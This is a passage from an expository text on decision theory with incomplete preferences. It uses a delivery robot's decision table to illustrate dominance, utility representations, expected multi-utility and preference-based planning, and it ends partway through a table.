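The third way is to toss a coin, which avoids favouring either action. The designer can toss it once while filling in the table, which keeps the robot deterministic, or the robot can toss it on every trip, in which case its rows must contain probabilities. Tossing a coin doesn't prevent the clash between rows, since separate tosses for crates and puddles will produce SSD a quarter of the time. With any of these methods, someone might also be able to exploit the agent through repeated choices, which a later section discusses.

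### The small-improvement test

If the owner were indifferent between going straight and taking the detour, either choice would need no further justification. When neither of two options X and Y is strictly better than the other, the *small-improvement test* can show that they are not equally good. The test compares X with Y⁺, an option slightly better than Y. If X and Y were equally good, Y⁺ would be strictly better than X, by transitivity. So if Y⁺ is not strictly better than X, then X and Y are incomparable.

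Schwarz's £10 bonus for losing one's hearing, described in the first section, works in this way. Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, use three options: saving a human life, winning some money and winning a larger sum. A person might prefer the larger sum to the smaller one but be unable to rank saving a life against either. This person isn't indifferent between saving a life and winning the smaller sum, because if they were, they would prefer the larger sum to saving a life. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are both undominated, and there is no best option.

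The test can establish incomparability but not indifference. If the improved option is better than the other, the original two may have been equally good, or they may have been incomparable and the improvement large enough to change that. For example, improving (5, 1) to (5, 0) makes it strictly better than (10, 0), but this doesn't show that (5, 1) and (10, 0) were equally good.

The test needs a third option because an agent's choices between the original two may look the same whether it is indifferent between them or cannot compare them. Nishimura and Ok note that if an agent is indifferent among all the options, or can compare none of them, every option in every set is undominated. Someone who only watched the agent choose from these sets could not tell indifference from incomparability.

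### Consistency across different sets of options

Economists often test choices by checking whether they fit together when options appear or disappear. Amartya Sen formulated two widely used conditions, alpha and beta, for a rule that selects one or more acceptable options from each set:

- **Alpha:** if the rule selects an option from a set, it also selects that option from every smaller set that contains it.
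- **Beta:** if the rule selects two options from a set, then from any larger set it selects both of them or neither.

The rule "select all undominated options" meets alpha, because if nothing in a set is strictly better than X, nothing in a subset is either. It doesn't always meet beta. From the robot's outcomes (5, 1) and (10, 0), the rule selects both. If (4, 1) becomes available, it eliminates (5, 1) but not (10, 0), so the rule now selects only one of the original pair. As in the small-improvement test, (4, 1) would have eliminated both if the first two outcomes had been equally good.

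Brandt and Dong (2022) collect the main theorems on these conditions in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*. They use a stronger form of beta that is equivalent to Sen's whenever alpha holds. A rule meets both alpha and beta exactly when some complete and transitive ranking produces its selections, so no such ranking can produce the selections of a rule that fails beta.

It doesn't show that the agent's ranking has gaps. If we declare all the owner's incomparable outcomes equally good, the ranking becomes complete but is no longer transitive, as the exercise from Schwarz showed. The strict comparisons don't change, and they alone determine which outcomes are undominated. An owner with gaps and an owner with intransitive ties would therefore accept the same outcomes from every set.

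Whether failing beta is irrational depends on the definition of rationality. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls choices rational if there is a single preorder, which may be incomplete, whose undominated options in each set are exactly the ones chosen. The robot's owner is rational by this definition.

Alpha can also fail when the designer picks a single option. Suppose the designer removes the dominated outcomes and then takes whichever remaining one comes first on the list (5, 1), (10, 0), (4, 1). From all three outcomes, the pick is (10, 0), because (4, 1) dominates (5, 1). From (5, 1) and (10, 0) alone, the pick is (5, 1). Removing the unchosen outcome (4, 1) has changed the choice, which violates alpha. This happens because the list places (5, 1) above (4, 1), contrary to the owner's ranking. If the list is a linear extension of that ranking, the pick is always the highest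 available outcome on the list, and removing other outcomes can't change it.

### Selection functions

All the methods so far start from a ranking of outcomes. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) offers a more general formalism in which a ranking is optional. It represents a choice situation as a function p: X → R, which it calls the *context*, where X is the set of actions, R the set of outcomes and p(x) the outcome of action x. In the robot's crates row, p(straight) = (5, 2) and p(detour) = (15, 0).

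A *selection function* takes a whole context and returns a set of acceptable actions. In symbols, it is a function ε: (X → R) → 𝒫(X), where 𝒫(X) is the set of all subsets of X. The familiar instruction to choose whatever maximizes utility is one example. Choosing an undominated action is another:

ε(p) = {x : there is no x′ with p(x′) strictly better than p(x)}

The formula printed in *Higher-Order Decision Theory* has "at least as good as" where it should have "strictly better". Every outcome is at least as good as itself, so the printed version would rule out every action. To fill a row, a designer needs a selection function that always returns at least one action, and a way to pick one when it returns several.

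The definition doesn't require R to have an order. For example, Hedges and colleagues describe a driver who is indifferent between three beaches. One highway leads to the first, two lead to the second and three lead to the third. The driver is worried about traffic jams and heads for the beach with the most highways. This choice can't come from a ranking of the beaches alone, because closing two of the three highways to the third beach would change the choice even though the driver could still reach all three beaches. A modeller could redefine the outcomes to include the number of highways, but the selection function represents the driver's rule directly.

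They also model an agent who considers only legal actions unless an illegal one yields more than some threshold, and a restaurant customer who always orders the second most expensive wine. The customer's rule violates alpha. Given bottles at £20, £30 and £40, the customer orders the £30 bottle, but switches to the £20 bottle if the £40 one sells out.

The formalism is therefore too general to recommend an action. One selection function returns only undominated actions, and another returns only dominated ones whenever there are any. Hedges and colleagues present the formalism as a common language for comparing models and leave open which model suits a given case. Anyone who uses a selection function to fill a decision table still has to defend the choice of function. For the robot, the owner's partial ranking already provides a reason to reject the detour when the corridor is clear.

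## What a utility function adds

A designer who fills the robot's table from a fixed priority list is already close to using a utility function, because numbering the outcomes from the bottom of the list to the top gives better outcomes higher numbers. Such numbers always exist for a finite set of outcomes. What the numbers add to the ranking depends on whether it leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared and whether the agent also has to compare lotteries.

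### Scoring a finite set

There is a simple way to produce the numbers without a list. Give each option X a score N(X), the number of options that X is at least as good as, counting X itself. For any preorder:

- If X ≽ Y, then N(X) ≥ N(Y), because by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as.
- If X is strictly better than Y, then N(X) > N(Y), because X counts towards its own score but not towards Y's.

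If the ranking is complete, we can also recover it from the scores. When N(X) ≥ N(Y), Y cannot be strictly better than X, so X ≽ Y. The scores are then a utility function that matches the ranking exactly.

The robot owner's ranking is incomplete, and its six outcomes have these scores:

| Outcome | At least as good as | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | All six | 6 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 0), (15, 0), (25, 0) | 3 |
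| (5, 1) | (5, 1), (5, 2) | 2 |
| (15, 0) | (15, 0), (25, 0) | 2 |
| (5, 2) | (5, 2) | 1 |
| (25, 0) | (25, 0) | 1 |

The scores keep all of the owner's strict preferences, but they also rank (10, 0) above (5, 1), although the owner never compared the two. They also settle the two open rows. The detour wins at the crates and going straight wins at the puddle, each by 2 to 1, which gives the table SDS.

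These verdicts depend on which outcomes are in the set. Suppose the designer adds (6, 3) and (7, 3), which no action in this corridor leads to. Both are worse than (5, 2) and incomparable with (15, 0). The score of (5, 2) rises to 3, while (15, 0) stays at 2. The robot now goes straight at the crates and its table becomes SSS, although the owner's preferences between the original outcomes haven't changed.

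Counting doesn't work for infinite sets, where many scores would be infinite. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) proves that suitable numbers still exist if the outcomes are "separable", which roughly means that some countable set of outcomes has a member between any two ranked ones. Like the scores, these numbers respect every strict preference but also rank incomparable pairs.

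Without separability there may be no such numbers. Easwaran imagines somebody entering heaven who chooses a whole number for how good each of infinitely many days will be. One sequence of days is better than another if it is higher on all but finitely many days. Given any countable list of sequences, we can construct one that is better than all of them by making day n higher than each of the first n days of the first n sequences. But any set of real numbers without a highest member contains a countable list that eventually exceeds each member. So no assignment of real numbers can respect all the preferences between sequences.

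### Several functions that must agree

A single utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, but a set of functions can leave some pairs unranked. The owner's rule already has this form. Let u₁ be minus the number of minutes late and u₂ be minus the number of broken items. Then X ≽ Y exactly when u₁(X) ≥ u₁(Y) and u₂(X) ≥ u₂(Y). If u₁ is higher for one outcome and u₂ is higher for the other, the two outcomes are incomparable.

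Every preorder on a finite set has a representation of this kind. For each option Z, define a function that gives X the value 1 if X ≽ Z and 0 otherwise. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity every function that gives Y a 1 also gives X a 1. If X ≽ Y is false, the function for Y gives Y a 1 and X a 0, so X doesn't score at least as high as Y on every function. This method uses one function per option, which is usually more than necessary. It would use six functions for the robot's six outcomes, when two are enough.

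The *order dimension* of a partial order is the smallest number of functions that can represent it in this way. The owner's ranking has dimension two, because a single function would make every pair of options comparable.

Some rankings need at least three functions. Suppose the robot carries parcels A, B and C for three different people, and one delivery is at least as good as another if it includes every parcel in the other. Delivering only A is incomparable with delivering B and C, so some function must rank A above BC. That function must also rank AB and AC at least as high as A, and BC at least as high as either B or C alone. It therefore ranks AC above B and AB above C, so it can't be the function that ranks B above AC or the one that ranks C above AB. Those two must also differ from each other, by the same argument, so the ranking needs at least three functions. Three are enough, one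 for each parcel, recording whether it arrives.

Replacing an order with one number is common outside decision theory too. In *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, Hack (2024) observes that studies of intelligent systems usually measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, although the underlying notion is a preorder called majorization, which no single function represents faithfully in general. Under majorization, one distribution is at least as uncertain as another if its most probable outcome is no more probable than the other's, its two most probable outcomes together are no more probable than the other's top two, and so on. The distributions (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are incomparable because the first has the larger top probability (0.5 against 0.4), while the second has the larger sum of its top two (0.8 against 0.75). Entropy still ranks the second as slightly more uncertain,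 at 1.52 bits against 1.5.

### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth has proposed reading each function as the utility function of a committee member who can veto any change from one option to another. In the example in his *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David must share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni.

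The robot's committee would have one member who cares about lateness and one who cares about breakages. Its decisions would depend on the default it starts from. If the default is to take the detour everywhere, both members agree to go straight when the corridor is clear, but the breakage member vetoes any other change, and the result is SDD. If the default is to go straight everywhere, the lateness member vetoes every detour, and the result is SSS. A designer who adopts this reading still has to choose a default, because the owner's ranking doesn't supply one.

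Wentworth originally thought that such a committee had no reason to change its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* withdraws that claim, because the members can bargain. John could give up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy if David gave up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The committee would then have a complete ranking of the three toppings. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can make each concession take effect with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only net change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni.

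This bargain requires the members to have similar beliefs about which offers will come. In the basic version, they must also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth admits this is odd, though it could describe a designer who sets an agent's preferences in advance, and he suggests that members who planned ahead throughout would reach a similar result. The argument supports filling some gaps, but not one particular way of filling them. In the robot's case, both members would prefer any of several complete rankings to a stalemate, but they could still disagree about which one to adopt.

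### An exchange rate for the robot

The obvious way to merge the robot's two functions into one is to set an exchange rate, counting each broken item as k minutes of delay for some positive k. The outcome (m, b) then counts as m + kb minutes of delay, and the negative of that total is a utility function.

The owner's ranking already settles the row for a clear corridor. At the crates, the penalty is 5 + 2k for going straight and 15 for the detour, so going straight is better when k is below 5. At the puddle, the penalty is 5 + k for going straight and 25 for the detour, so going straight is better when k is below 20.

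| Cost of one broken item | Crates | Puddle | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 minutes | Straight | Straight | SSS |
| Between 5 and 20 minutes | Detour | Straight | SDS |
| Above 20 minutes | Detour | Detour | SDD |

SSS and SDS tie at exactly 5 minutes, and SDS and SDD tie at exactly 20. The previous section showed that no exchange rate selects SSD, which leaves three of the four tables that survived the row-by-row comparison. The next section shows that SSD is a bad choice even without an exchange rate.

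The owner doesn't need to know k exactly. If they know only that a broken item counts as between 8 and 15 minutes, every rate in that range selects SDS. The owner's ranking still has gaps, since (5, 1) counts as between 13 and 20 minutes and may be better or worse than (15, 0), but these gaps don't affect the robot's table. An owner whose estimates ran from 3 to 8 minutes would only need to work out whether the figure was above 5.

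### Why differences start to matter

In all these calculations, the robot's action determines the outcome, so only the order of the utilities matters. Squaring every positive utility, or applying any other function that keeps larger numbers larger, leaves the best action in every row unchanged.

A ranking of certain outcomes is not always enough to choose between lotteries. Suppose the owner counts each broken item as ten lost minutes and must choose between a certain loss of 15 minutes and a coin toss between no loss and a loss of 25 minutes. If utility is minus the loss, the coin toss has an average of −12.5 and is better than −15. If utility is minus the square of the loss, the coin toss has an average of −312.5 and is worse than −225. Both functions rank all certain outcomes identically. The owner's exchange rate therefore does not settle choices under uncertainty, because it does not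 specify how much worse a large loss is than a small one.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how preferences over lotteries can supply the missing information. Let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. A common modern formulation of their result uses four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third is continuity: if L is strictly better than M, and M is strictly better than N, then some mixture of L and N is strictly better than M and another is strictly worse, with both mixtures giving L and N positive probabilities. The fourth is independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0 and up to 1.

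An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when the average of u under L is at least as high as under M.

For an owner who cares only about lateness and whose preferences satisfy the axioms, we can set the utility of (0, 0) to 1 and the utility of (25, 0) to 0. The utility of (10, 0) is then the chance of being on time that would make a gamble between (0, 0) and (25, 0) exactly as good to the owner as being ten minutes late for certain. If that chance is 70%, (10, 0) has a utility of 0.7. The first ten minutes of delay then lower utility by 0.3 and the next fifteen lower it by 0.7, and these differences now have a meaning in terms of the owner's choices.

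Completeness and transitivity put all the lotteries into one ranking. Continuity ensures that a figure like the 70% exists. It rules out an owner who ranks lotteries by the expected number of broken items and uses lateness only to break ties. This owner prefers (0, 0) to (25, 0) and (25, 0) to (0, 1), but would rather be 25 minutes late for certain than accept even a tiny chance of (0, 1) in place of (0, 0). No mixture that includes both (0, 0) and (0, 1) therefore beats (25, 0). These preferences satisfy the other three axioms, but no single real-valued utility can represent them.

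Independence justifies the averaging. In a coin toss between (0, 0) and (10, 0), it lets us replace (10, 0) with its equivalent, a 70% chance of (0, 0) and a 30% chance of (25, 0). The lottery then reduces to an 85% chance of (0, 0) and a 15% chance of (25, 0), and 0.85 is the average of 1 and 0.7. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so any function au + b with a > 0 works as well as u, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. All these functions give the same ratios between utility differences.

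Many people's choices violate independence. In the economist Maurice Allais's famous example, most people prefer £1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of £1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain £1 million to prefer the 11% chance of £1 million too. Easwaran notes that Leonard Savage, who developed a major version of expected utility theory, considered such choices irrational, while others, such as Lara Buchak, have modified the theory to allow for sensitivity to risk.

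Averaging also has a defence that doesn't use the axioms. Over a long run of independent choices, the total utility is very likely to be close to the sum of the averages, so an agent who keeps choosing options with lower averages will probably end up worse off. Easwaran finds this unconvincing because a good series of choices can include bad ones, so the series' success doesn't justify each choice. No finite series guarantees this result, either, and the agent still needs a reason to prefer a high probability of a good total to, say, avoiding the worst possible total.

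Most of the controversy about utility functions concerns lotteries or completeness. A theorist who drops completeness but keeps independence and a suitable form of continuity gets a set of utility functions. One lottery is then at least as good as another when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

### The utility function that fits every table

Some writers claim that every agent already maximizes a utility function, whatever it does. For any decision table f, there is a function that gives 1 to each history in which all the agent's actions follow f, and 0 to every other history. An agent that uses f gets 1 whatever percepts arrive, and no agent can get more, so f maximizes this function.

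AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reports that the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against the argument that advanced AI systems must pursue goals because they will maximize expected utility. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximizes some function of this kind. According to the LessWrong post *Comment on Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal Directed Behavior*, Shah reasons that any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximizing a utility function does not imply having a goal. The post accepts this reasoning as technically sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goals.

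The construction proves that if outcomes can be whole histories, no pattern of behaviour can show that an agent fails to maximize utility. The axioms don't exclude the constructed utility function either, because they restrict how preferences over lotteries relate to each other and leave open what the agent prefers.

The utility function has no predictive value, because we need the whole table before we can write the function down. Suppose we have watched the robot go straight through a clear corridor and past the crates, and want to know what it will do at a puddle. Its table could be SSS or SSD. Each table has its own utility function, and the observations fit both equally well.

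A utility function built from a table also can't help a designer choose between tables. The function built from SDS gives SDS a 1, and the function built from DDD gives DDD a 1, so each table scores highest under its own function. The function for DDD also ranks being ten minutes late in a clear corridor above being on time, contrary to the owner's ranking.

Defining utility only on the robot's outcomes, the pairs of minutes and broken items, doesn't rule out any of its eight tables. The six outcomes are all different, so for any table, a utility function can assign 1 to the outcome the table selects in each row and 0 to the other, and the table maximizes that function. The restriction would matter if two percepts, such as a crate and a barrel, led to the same pair of outcomes. A robot that went straight past crates but detoured around barrels could then maximize a utility function on outcomes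 only if the function gave both outcomes the same utility.

The owner's view that less delay and fewer breakages are better rules out some tables here. Only SSS, SDS and SDD maximize a utility function that respects this view. A later section covers the separate question of whether a designer can express a preference between whole histories by adding up rewards at each step.

### Demski's case against utility on worlds

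If the useful content comes from the ranking, a theory of rational choice may not need to start with a utility function. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against what he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, a rational agent has a utility function on worlds, and a program can compute that function to any desired accuracy.

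His main example is a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it at some point is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can return 10 once it finds a press. If the agent never presses the button, the program searches forever, because no finite number of days can rule out a later press. No program can compute this utility function, even though the preference seems simple.

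Demski proposes assigning values directly to events, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. An event can be anything the agent can think about, such as "I press the button tomorrow", and it need not be made up of complete worlds. If A and B cannot both happen, the value of "A or B" must be the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/4 to pressing the button on day one, 1/8 to day two, 1/16 to day three and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. The situation starts with a value of 0. After one day without a press, the probability of ever pressing falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3, and after two days they fall to 1/5 and −6. The agent can calculate these values without examining an infinite history. Since pressing the button is worth 10, it would in fact press immediately.

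In a critical review posted with the essay, the reviewer replies that this example is unusually convenient. Suppose somebody picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program stops after n steps. Anyone can simulate the days one by one, but no program can calculate, to arbitrary accuracy, the probability that the button is ever pressed. Moving from worlds to events doesn't remove the difficulty. The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions.

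For an agent with a limited lifetime, the computability argument has little force. If the button works for only a thousand days, a program can check them all. More generally, a utility function that assigns rational values to finitely many histories can be written as a finite table, and a program can look up the values.

This reply does not answer Demski's other argument. People care about things like tables, chairs and other people, and a utility function on physical configurations would have to identify them among the particles. The reviewer agrees that this is a problem but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't explain how the agent forms its concepts or revises its values as it learns. A designer can avoid part of the problem by defining utility on everyday descriptions, as the robot's owner does with minutes and broken items. Demski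 still gives the agent numerical expected values, so his argument does not support leaving outcomes unranked.

### Easwaran's order of construction

Easwaran keeps utility but objects to how theorists usually justify it. Theorists in the tradition of Savage and Jeffrey start with preferences and construct utilities as numbers to represent them. On this view, "Prefer the option with the higher expected utility" isn't advice, because an agent whose preferences don't fit the numbers doesn't have those utilities. Easwaran wants an agent's beliefs and values to explain what it ought to prefer.

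He therefore builds up a ranking of acts in stages, starting from a ranking of outcomes that may have gaps:

1. One act is better than another if it leads to a better outcome in every possible state of the world.
2. Two acts are equally good if one can be turned into the other by swapping outcomes between equally probable states. Winning a prize on heads is as good as winning it on tails.
3. Two acts are equally good if one gains a certain amount in some states and loses the same amount in equally probable states.

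Suppose a coin toss pays 3 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails. The first two stages cannot rank it against a guaranteed 1 unit, because it pays more on heads and less on tails. The third stage lets us move 1.5 units from heads to tails, which leaves 1.5 in both cases. That is more than 1, so the coin toss is better. Easwaran proves that under standard assumptions these rules give the comparisons that expected utility theory makes, and also some that it cannot make because the averages are infinite.

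The most serious objection concerns the third stage, which assumes that differences between outcomes have sizes. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach, an agent's preferences over lotteries determine those sizes, as with the owner's 70% chance. Easwaran cannot use that method without reversing his order of explanation. He leaves open what makes one difference as large as another, and concedes that an answer might lead back to the kind of theory he wants to replace.

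The objection doesn't apply to the first two stages, which use only the order of the outcomes and the probabilities of the states. Easwaran designed the construction so that later stages add comparisons without reversing earlier ones. The robot's owner can therefore use the first two stages now, and any comparison they produce will still hold if the owner later decides how bad a broken item is.

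## Comparing whole tables when outcomes are uncertain

Within a row, the robot's action determines the outcome. But nobody knows before a trip which percept the camera will return, so a whole table is a lottery over outcomes. The owner's rule ranks only outcomes, so to compare tables the designer has to extend it to lotteries, ideally without adding opinions the owner doesn't hold.

### Stochastic dominance

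A set of outcomes is *increasing* if, for each outcome in it, it also contains every outcome at least as good. Under the owner's rule, the outcomes with nothing broken form an increasing set, because anything at least as good as one of them also has nothing broken. The outcomes that are exactly five minutes late do not form one, because (0, 0) is better than (5, 1) but isn't in the set.

One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as much probability to every increasing set and more to at least one. An increasing set is like a standard that a delivery might have to meet, such as "at most fifteen minutes late and at most one item broken". An outcome that meets such a standard still meets it after being improved. A dominating lottery is at least as likely to meet whichever standard of this kind the owner turns out to care about.

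A ranking with gaps has more increasing sets than a complete ranking of the same outcomes. The robot's six outcomes have twelve non-empty increasing sets, but would have only six if the owner ranked them all from best to worst. Each additional set is another test that a lottery must pass to dominate another, so leaving some outcomes unranked leaves more lotteries unranked too.

Dominance is easier to check when two lotteries have the same number of equally likely outcomes. The first lottery dominates the second if their outcomes can be paired one-to-one so that the first lottery's outcome is at least as good in every pair and strictly better in at least one. This works because any increasing set that contains the worse member of a pair also contains the better one. Conversely, by Hall's marriage theorem, such a pairing exists whenever one of these lotteries dominates the other.

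### A dominated table

The row-by-row comparison left four tables: SSS, SSD, SDS and SDD. The outcomes of SSD and SDS pair off as follows:

| Outcome under SSD | Outcome under SDS | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Same |
| (5, 2) | (5, 1) | SDS better |
| (25, 0) | (15, 0) | SDS better |

SDS therefore dominates SSD, although both of SSD's open rows contain undominated actions. Five of the twelve increasing sets show how all four tables compare:

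| Standard | SSS | SSD | SDS | SDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 minutes late | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Nothing broken | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| At most 15 minutes late | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| At most one item broken | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| At most 15 minutes late and one item broken | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

SDS does at least as well as SSD in every row. The first two rows show that none of SSS, SDS and SDD dominates another, so these three tables remain.

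The pairing matches outcomes from different rows of the decision table. Someone who fills in the crates row and then the puddle row never makes that comparison. Easwaran's construction, described in the previous section, gives the same verdict. Because crates and puddle are equally probable, its second stage allows us to swap SSD's outcomes in those two states. SDS is then at least as good in every state, and the first stage ranks it higher.

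Manski (2008) gives an example of the same mistake without probabilities in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*. A farmer has three fields. The first can hold corn or soy, the second can hold soy or lie fallow, and the third can hold corn or lie fallow. In a season that favours corn, a field of corn earns 2 and a field of soy loses 1. In a season that favours soy, the figures are swapped. A fallow field earns nothing. Every option in each field is undominated, because it does better than the other option in one season and worse in the other season. Suppose the farmer plants corn in the first field and leaves the other two fallow, for a total of 2 or −1. Planting corn, soy and corn would earn 3 or 0, which is better in either season.

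The farmer collects from all three fields at once, so a gain in one can directly offset a loss in another. The robot meets only one percept per trip, so comparing its tables depends on how likely the percepts are. Suppose the chances are 40% clear, 40% crates and 20% puddle. The robot is then at most five minutes late 80% of the time with SSD and 60% of the time with SDS, so SDS no longer dominates SSD. But if the robot can toss a coin, it still has a table that dominates SSD. If it always goes straight at puddles and detours around crates half the time, its lottery is 40% (0, 0), 20% (5, 2), 20% (5, 1) and 20% (15, 0). Compared with SSD, this lottery replaces half of the (5, 2) outcomes with (5, 1) and all the (25, 0) outcomes with (15, 0). A similar mixture exists for any known, positive chances of crates and puddles.

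Removing dominated actions from each row is still safe, because replacing a dominated action with a better one always improves the lottery if the percept has a positive probability. But the surviving tables need a second comparison, and there may be many of them. Twenty rows with two surviving actions each give more than a million tables. The designer can avoid this comparison by using a fixed priority list that agrees with the owner's ranking. If we number the outcomes from the bottom of the list to the top, the resulting table has the highest possible average, so no other table can dominate it, since a dominating table would have a higher average.

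### Sets of utility functions

Stochastic dominance also has an equivalent definition in terms of utility functions. One lottery gives every increasing set at least as much probability as another lottery does exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every utility function that never gives a worse outcome a higher number.

To see why, suppose one lottery has at least as high an average as another under every one of the functions. For any increasing set, one of these functions gives 1 to the outcomes in the set and 0 to the rest, and its average is the probability of the set. The first lottery is therefore at least as likely to produce an outcome in the set. Conversely, suppose the first lottery is at least as likely as the second to produce an outcome in each increasing set. We can build any of the functions from such sets. For example, if a function takes the values 0, 2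 and 5, its average is 2 times the probability of getting at least 2, plus 3 times the probability of getting 5. The outcomes that meet each condition form an increasing set, so the first lottery has at least as high an average.

An owner who rejects the averaging in expected utility theory can still accept dominance, because this equivalence is not the only way to describe dominance. Manski points out that for numerical outcomes, one lottery dominates another exactly when its median, its tenth percentile and every other quantile are at least as high, and at least one is higher.

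An owner who accepts the independence axiom can go further. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes and that the owner's preferences over lotteries meet three conditions:

1. They form a preorder, which may leave some lotteries incomparable.
2. They satisfy independence, so mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change how they compare.
3. They are continuous. If L₁ ≽ M₁, L₂ ≽ M₂ and so on, and these lotteries approach L and M, then L ≽ M.

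There is then a set U of utility functions such that L ≽ M exactly when the average of u under L is at least as high as under M for every u in U. Conversely, any non-empty set of utility functions defines preferences that meet the three conditions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published this result, the *expected multi-utility theorem*, in 2004, in a more general form that also covers many infinite sets of outcomes.

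The proof for finitely many outcomes is geometric. Subtracting the probabilities in M from those in L gives a list of differences. Independence implies that whether L ≽ M depends only on this list. The lists for which L ≽ M form a convex cone, meaning that scaling one by a positive number or adding two together gives another list in the cone. Continuity implies that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the set of lists for which every weighted sum in some collection is at least zero, and the weights in each sum are the values of one utility function.

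Aumann's 1962 theorem provides a single utility function that gives a higher average utility to any strictly better lottery, but the function also ranks incomparable lotteries, so we can't recover the preferences from it. Aumann dropped completeness partly for normative reasons. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), he found all the axioms implausible as descriptions of people, but only completeness hard to accept even as a standard for them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had called it "very dubious" whether it was appropriate to treat completeness as valid.

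A smaller set of utility functions compares more lotteries, because fewer functions have to agree. Suppose the owner is willing to judge tables by two averages, minutes late and items broken. The set U then contains just two functions:

| Table | Average minutes late | Average items broken |
|---|---|---|
| SSS | 3.3 | 1 |
| SDS | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| SSD | 10 | 0.67 |
| SDD | 13.3 | 0 |

SDS beats SSD on both averages, and the other three tables remain incomparable. Averaging matters in other cases, such as the previous section's coin toss between no delay and 25 minutes, which has a lower average delay than a certain 15 minutes but does not dominate it. An owner who thinks long delays do disproportionate damage should therefore not accept these two functions as the whole set.

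### Planning with partially ordered goals

Computer scientists have used stochastic dominance to plan for robots whose users have incomplete preferences. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, describe a bee robot that pollinates the garden of a man named Bob. Its battery lasts for twelve time steps. It must hide when it meets a bird, and it can't pollinate in the rain. Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

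- **p₁:** tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower
- **p₂:** two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids
- **p₃:** tulips only
- **p₄:** only daisies, only orchids or nothing

He considers p₁ the best and p₄ the worst, and cannot compare p₂ with p₃.

These goals are *temporal*, meaning they depend on the order of events, so the planner has to rank histories. It uses a *preference automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that updates its state after each event. Six states are enough for Bob's garden. Each state belongs to one of four groups, one for each outcome, and a graph records which groups Bob prefers. To compare two histories, the planner runs both through the automaton and compares the groups they end in. Like the delivery robot's stored bit, the automaton's state keeps only the part of the past that affects the comparison.

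In the 2022 version, the user supplies the automaton. In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) show how to build it from a ranked list of goals. They make a small automaton for each goal, run them in parallel and keep only the most preferred goals that a history achieves. One history is at least as good as another if each of its most preferred goals is at least as good as some most preferred goal of the other.

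When goals can be achieved together, this rule can oddly favor achieving fewer of them. Suppose the only goals are to deliver parcel A and to deliver parcel B, and the user can't compare them. A history that delivers only A then ranks strictly above one that delivers both, because B, one of the second history's most preferred goals, isn't at least as good as A. The user can fix this by listing "deliver both" as a third goal above the other two. Bob doesn't have this problem, because no history achieves two of his outcomes.

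The planner must also compare policies, each of which produces a lottery over the four outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues consider three ways of doing so, which they take from a 1987 paper by William Massey. All three compare the probabilities of increasing sets, but they use different sets:

- The *strong* order uses every increasing set, so it is the same as stochastic dominance.
- The *weak* order takes each outcome in turn and uses the set of everything at least as good.
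- The *weak\** order takes each outcome in turn and uses the set of everything except that outcome and those it is at least as good as.

The paper includes an example with the same pattern of preferences as Bob's. Suppose policy X gives p₂ a 50% chance, p₃ 30% and p₄ 20%, while policy Y gives p₁ 30%, p₂ 20% and p₄ 50%.

| Set | X | Y | Orders that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0% | 30% | Strong, weak |
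| p₁ or p₂ | 50% | 50% | All three |
| p₁ or p₃ | 30% | 30% | All three |
| p₁, p₂ or p₃ | 80% | 50% | Strong, weak\* |

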